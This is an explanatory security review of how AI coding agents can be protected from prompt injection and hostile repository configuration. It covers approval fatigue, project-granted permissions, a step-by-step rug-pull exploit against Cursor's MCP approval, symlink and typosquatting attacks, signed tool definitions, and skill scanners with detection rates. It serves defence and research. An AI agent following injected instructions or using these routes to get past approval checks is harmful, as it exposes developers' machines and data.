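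Network limits can stop an agent from contacting an unknown server. They are less effective when an approved service can carry stolen data out, as Microsoft Teams did in EchoLeak and GitHub did in Invariant Labs' demonstration. Filters on the text of commands have proved unreliable because an attacker can usually perform the same action with a different command.

The order in which an agent does its work can also limit damage. Meta suggests that an agent could search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An instruction from the web would still be in the context, but the agent could no longer send out what it found in those systems. The switch has to be one-way, or the agent could read something private and then go back online.

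### Human approval

A person can catch harms that a program cannot recognise. A user who reads a draft email before it is sent may notice that it has the wrong recipient or asks a colleague to ignore an alert. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this check suits an email assistant on a desktop computer, because the user has just requested the email and expects to see it. Checking by voice, on a phone or a watch, would be much harder.

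Even a careful user could miss stolen data that an injection had hidden in an email with invisible characters like those in the Rules File Backdoor. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an assistant that runs commands to show users many approval requests that only a computer expert could understand, and they think an attacker could easily make a harmful command look innocuous. They consider it impractical for users to approve every step of the database agent's work, because the number of requests grows with each question and each query.

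People may also stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", and Meta warns of users who blindly confirm a warning. The concern is plausible and fits Invariant Labs' remark that many users choose "Always Allow". But these are warnings or impressions, without figures for how often people approve a harmful action or how quickly their attention declines.

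If fatigue is the problem, fewer and clearer requests should help. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracking data flow, as CaMeL does, could make human checks more efficient. The client might ask the user only when a value from an untrusted source would determine where private data goes, and show where that value came from.

Anthropic has reduced the number of requests in a different way, by having a second model review most actions. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the company made this feature, called auto mode, the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans in 2026. Unlike a human reviewer, the second model does not get tired, but an attacker may be able to mislead it as well.

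## What would make third-party configuration safe to accept?

CaMeL and FIDES protect an agent only if its user can trust whoever configured it, and a developer who clones a stranger's repository can't be sure of that. She could refuse all of the repository's hooks, permission rules and tool servers, but she may need some of them to work on the project. The client can reduce the risk by limiting what a project may configure, or by applying her approval only to the exact configuration she saw.

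### How common risky configuration is

Kapner and colleagues at Red Hat published the most detailed figures in September 2026. They found 9,295 candidate repositories through GitHub topics, README files that mention agent configuration, thirty curated lists and plugin marketplaces. They removed 3,065 with no configuration components, 1,633 with only instruction files, and 1,322 with a single type of component and fewer than five skills. They then dropped another 104, mostly duplicates, which left 3,171. Of these, 2,660 were setups, which combine at least two types of component, and 511 were collections of skills.

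A scanner then searched each repository for declarations that leave a tool server's version open or grant broad rights in advance.

| Declaration | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with the relevant component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server package with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% of those with MCP configuration |
| Permission rule that approves a broad class of commands | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% of those with hooks or settings |
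| Skill that approves broad tool use in advance | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% of those with skills |
| At least one of these | 409 | 15.4% | Does not apply |

The 24.5% matters most to a developer about to approve a project's tool servers, because in that share of the setups that declare such servers, the program she starts may differ from the one the author tested. A typical broad permission rule approves every Python command, whatever the program does. A skill's advance approval is more limited, at least in Claude Code, where it expires when the user sends the next message.

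These figures count declarations, not harm. An unpinned package may never cause trouble, and developers may have good reasons for granting a broad permission. Kapner and colleagues did not test whether clients loaded the files or whether users' own rules restricted them, and they don't know how many risky declarations the scanner missed. The sample isn't random and leaves out private company repositories, so the 15.4% figure does not describe GitHub as a whole.

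### Rights that a project grants itself

A client can refuse to take certain settings from a project's own files. According to Utevsky, Claude Code already does this for auto mode and for the setting for where the agent stores its memory. He proposes extending this restriction to rules that allow tool calls and to the two settings that approve a project's MCP servers. Those settings would take effect only if they came from the developer, her employer or the command line. The restriction would also have to cover the local settings file, which normally belongs to the developer, because a hostile repository could include one.

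The ban would stop whoever writes a tool server from also approving it, as happened in TrustFall. But it could encourage developers to grant broader rights themselves. If a developer approves all project servers in her personal settings to avoid prompts in her team's repository, the approval also covers every repository she clones later. Utevsky's proposal to show a separate prompt for each new server would limit this.

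Anthropic takes a less strict approach. Claude Code's trust dialog now lists a project's allow rules so the developer can review them before they take effect. The version Utevsky tested in spring listed nothing. Claude Code applies a team's shared restrictions immediately, without asking for consent. A developer's own rule against an action overrides a project rule that allows it, but she has to anticipate the action.

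Claude Code ties this trust to the repository's location, so a later update could apparently add an allow rule under the consent the developer gave earlier. The attacker may not need an update. Utevsky mentions a later attack, SymJack, in which a disguised file copy writes dangerous settings through a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. The copy happens after the developer has accepted the trust dialog, so the repository can look harmless when she checks it.

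### Settings fixed by an administrator

An employer can use managed settings to make Claude Code ignore all permission rules except the employer's, or to allow only listed MCP servers. Utevsky points out that a developer can also put a managed settings file on her own machine. This protects her in ways her personal settings can't, because a project's settings can override those. For example, Anthropic warns that turning off hooks in personal settings is not enough for a non-interactive run, because the repository can turn them back on.

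However, managed settings do not reach every session. Anthropic's *Managed settings* says that sessions in its own cloud do not read a policy file stored on a company laptop. Cowork, a feature of Anthropic's desktop app, does not fetch policies set in the company's web console. An employer that uses both cloud sessions and Cowork may therefore need to set its policy in both the file and the console.

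Adding a second policy can weaken the first. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked policy source that sets anything and ignores most settings in the others. If an administrator adds one minor preference in the web console, Claude Code could stop applying most of a strict policy stored on each laptop. It gives no warning, although its status screen lists the sources it skipped. Administrators can choose to combine the sources instead.

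A strict policy can also interfere with ordinary work. If an employer allows only its own permission rules, Cowork loses its advance approval to write in the folder a user has connected.

### Consent for each server

When a general trust dialog does not show what will start, a separate prompt for each server addresses the problem. Utevsky recommends that this prompt default to refusal. Kapner and colleagues recommend that clients show the exact package version and the rights it would actually have, given folder trust, other permission rules and any sandbox.

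The developer would still have to judge whether an unfamiliar program was safe. Utevsky suggests that teams use automated checks to flag commands with embedded code. Even if the developer judges correctly, her approval protects her only until the server changes.

### Approval that lapses when the content changes

Cursor used to require the user's approval before it started a project's MCP server for the first time, but it recorded only the server's name. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed how someone with write access to a shared repository could exploit this.

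1. The attacker adds a server whose command does something harmless, such as printing a line of text.
2. The victim opens the project and approves the server.
3. The attacker keeps the server's name but replaces its command with one that gives him remote control of her machine.
4. Cursor runs the new command without asking when she downloads the change or reopens the editor. It runs the command again each time she opens the project.

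This is a rug pull on the command that starts the server, so the attack does not depend on misleading the model. According to the GCVE vulnerability record (2025), the flaw affected Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier, and an attacker could also have edited the file on the victim's machine. The security company Tenable lists its severity as 7.2 out of 10 and says nobody exploited it before disclosure.

Cursor released a fix on 29 July 2025, 13 days after Check Point reported the flaw. The release notes did not mention it, but Charikov and colleagues tested the release and found that any change to the configuration, even an added space, now triggered a new approval prompt. Other controls need the same protection. Utevsky suggests that users approve each server by name and that administrators list trusted names, but a hostile repository could give its own server one of those names.

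A client can detect changes with a hash, the kind of fingerprint Codex stores for each hook. After the developer approves a server's command, the client starts the server again only if the current command has the same hash as the approved one. With a good hash function, an attacker cannot in practice find a different command with the same hash.

As with the Codex hook review, the hash does not cover a script that the command runs. In one of Charikov and colleagues' tests, the configuration started a separate script that opened the remote connection. An attacker could include a harmless script under that name, wait for approval and then change only the script.

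The client could hash the script *s* together with the command *c*, as H(*c*, *s*). But the script may load other files or download code when it runs, and the client would have to find and check all of these. It is easier to package the program with everything it needs and hash the whole package, although the hash still does not cover what the program downloads later.

### Pinned versions

An unpinned tool server can change even if every file in the repository stays the same. Its declaration names a package without a version, so the registry may supply a newer release the next time the client starts the server. A hash of the approved text doesn't detect this update because the text hasn't changed.

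Pinning specifies the exact version to use. A developer who had pinned an earlier version of Cline's command-line tool, for instance, would not have received the release that installed OpenClaw. Kapner and colleagues also recommend image digests, which identify a release by a hash of the packaged program and its files rather than by its version number.

Pinning a package doesn't necessarily fix the versions of its dependencies. That requires a lockfile, which records the exact version of each one. An unpinned package may not update at every start, because the package manager can reuse a copy already on the machine. Two colleagues with the same declaration may therefore run different code.

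Pinning delays security fixes until someone changes the pinned version, and that person has to decide whether to trust the new release. Pinning also can't make the first version safe. It doesn't protect against changes to a remote tool server either, because the server's owner can change the program at any time.

### Signed tool definitions

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP that would let clients verify who wrote a tool's definition and whether it has changed. The provider signs the tool's name, description, parameters, version and required permissions with a private key. The client checks the signature with the matching public key and asks the user to approve the tool. It then stores the approved version and a hash of the definition.

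If the content later changes under the same version number, the client treats the change as tampering and asks for approval again. A newer version also requires approval. The client's policy determines whether to allow an older version, warn the user or block it.

Signatures mainly address impersonation. In MCPSecBench, an attack using a tool with almost the same name as an honest one succeeded in every run. With ETDI, the impostor would have to steal the honest provider's key to produce its signature. The client would still need a reliable way to learn which public key belonged to which provider. A hostile provider could also sign its own tool under its own name, so a valid signature shows where a description came from but not whether it is safe.

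ETDI deals less well with hidden changes to a tool's behaviour. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose provider alters its code weeks after approval, without changing the version number, so that it searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads them. An ETDI definition can include a hash of the tool's technical interface, which would reveal a change to that interface. But the provider could add the search without changing the interface or the definition, so the old signature would remain valid.

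Bhatt and colleagues therefore add limits on what an approved tool may do. The tool receives only the permissions the user granted, and a policy engine can check each call against rules about the user, the data or the tools called earlier. These limits would stop the wallpaper tool if it had to request access to the documents, but not if it ran as a local program that could read them directly.

The paper supports its design with a prototype and a security analysis but reports no tests against attackers. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that signing keys are hard to manage, policy checks slow down tool calls, and frequent approvals could burden users. The scheme would also help only if tool providers and clients adopted it widely.

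### Scanning skills before installation

A scanner can look for harmful content that a hash or signature check would let through. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) scans a skill before the agent receives it. It first searches the text for 530 patterns associated with attacks, such as access to stored credentials. If it finds none, it passes the skill to the agent. Otherwise it sends the suspicious passages, with up to 500 characters of context on each side, to GPT-5.4-mini, which judges whether the skill is malicious. SkillGate can then block the skill, quarantine it or issue a warning.

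Yang and colleagues tested SkillGate on 1,500 harmless skills from public repositories and 150 malicious ones that the benchmark's creators made by hand. They compared it with ClawVet, which relies only on pattern matching, and Cisco's SkillScanner, which can also use a model to assess skills.

| Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.1% |
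| SkillGate's patterns alone | 90.0% | 27.1% |
| SkillGate's model reading every file in full | 80.4% | 1.8% |
| ClawVet | 89.3% | 50.4% |
| SkillScanner, medium severity or above | 47.3% | 17.4% |
| SkillScanner with a model | 18.0% | 0.7% |

SkillGate's main advantage is that it raises few false alarms. Two thirds of the skills matched no pattern and were not sent to the model. Together with the shorter extracts, this reduced the model's input by 77% compared with reading every file in full. A check took 0.8 seconds on average, or 2.2 seconds when it used the model, which is fast enough to run during installation.

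The system still missed about 35 of the 150 malicious skills. The patterns missed 15, so the model never assessed those, and the model wrongly cleared about 20 more. Yang and colleagues also assumed an attacker who did not know about SkillGate or its patterns. Since they have published both, a real attacker could revise a skill until it passed.

The installation check also combines and screens only the package's Markdown files, so a harmful script could apparently pass if the written instructions looked ordinary. An instruction to back up files to an attacker's server, like the one in Skill-Inject, might not match any of the check's patterns. A skill that loads instructions from a web page could be harmless when scanned and dangerous later.

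How much a developer should trust an alarm depends on how common malicious skills are. If 1% of 10,000 skills are malicious, at these rates SkillGate would catch about 77 of them and flag about 112 harmless ones, so most alarms would be false. Yang and colleagues cite a report that about 20% of the skills in one registry, ClawHub, were malicious. If 20% of the 10,000 skills were malicious, about 94% of alarms would be correct, but SkillGate would still miss more than 460 of the 2,000 malicious skills.

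### A permission rule that two programs misread

A scanner can also misclassify permission rules if it doesn't account for how the client applies them. Kapner and colleagues' scanner initially flagged rules that pre-approve the file-search program find as permission to run anything, because find can run another program on each file it finds. In Claude Code, however, such a rule does not cover the forms of find that run programs or delete files, which still require separate approval.

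The Red Hat team had written a second program to check the scanner's results, but it relied on the same mistaken assumption. Across the full audit, the two programs agreed on 98.7% of the findings that the second could confirm or refute, but this agreement could not reveal the error they shared. The team discovered it by consulting Anthropic's documentation and removed 62 findings. The correction had only a small effect on the overall results, but a developer who received one of those warnings might have deleted a useful rule.

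A scanner can also underestimate how much a rule permits. Anthropic gives the example of devbox, which runs commands inside a prepared development environment. A rule that approves everything run through devbox names only one program but permits any command. Kapner and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner omits some build tools and Git permissions that can run code. The meaning of a setting can change between versions of a client, as it did when Claude Code stopped accepting bypass mode from project files. A scanner therefore needs separate, tested rules for each client and version.

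Dangerous combinations of components are even harder to detect. Kapner and colleagues tried to find setups in which one component read credentials and another sent them over the network. The scanner flagged six repositories, but all were false positives. Five were simply using a key with the service that had issued it.

### Teams that share configuration

Utevsky argues that developers have no legitimate reason to commit the settings that approve tool servers or commands, but Anthropic's documentation recommends committing them for teams that want to share permissions, hooks and MCP servers. Shared configuration gives new colleagues a working setup and can apply the same safety checks to everyone. It is also common among the projects Kapner and colleagues studied, 1,063 of which contained MCP configuration. The projects in the study were more likely than most to share their tooling, but the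 finding still makes it hard to believe that such files rarely have a good purpose.

If clients ignored the approvals in a team's shared configuration file, each member would have to copy them, and do so again whenever they changed. Some would probably choose a broad personal approval instead, which would be riskier when they opened a stranger's repository. Tying approval to the file's content seems a better compromise, because the team can keep one shared file and each member approves the exact version that will run.

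If a team of 20 changed its configuration once a week, its members would still have to answer 20 prompts a week between them, most for harmless changes. The client could reduce this number by ignoring changes in spacing and prompting only when a change granted new rights or altered what would run. Teams could also require a colleague to review every change to the configuration files, so that an attacker with one person's account could not easily alter them.

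Code editors had a similar problem before agents became common. VS Code prompts the user to say whether she trusts the people who wrote the files in a folder. If she doesn't, she can still read the code in a restricted mode, which doesn't run the project's automated tasks. Utevsky thinks developers click through this prompt dozens of times a week, though he gives no data. The fake recruiters described earlier got past the prompt by giving developers a plausible reason to trust the project.

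The restricted mode is more useful than the prompt because it lets the developer inspect a project before deciding. An agent needs further limits in this mode than an editor does, because an editor can usually display a hostile file safely, but an agent that reads the same file may follow instructions in it. This is a good reason for Gemini CLI's restricted mode to ask before every tool call.
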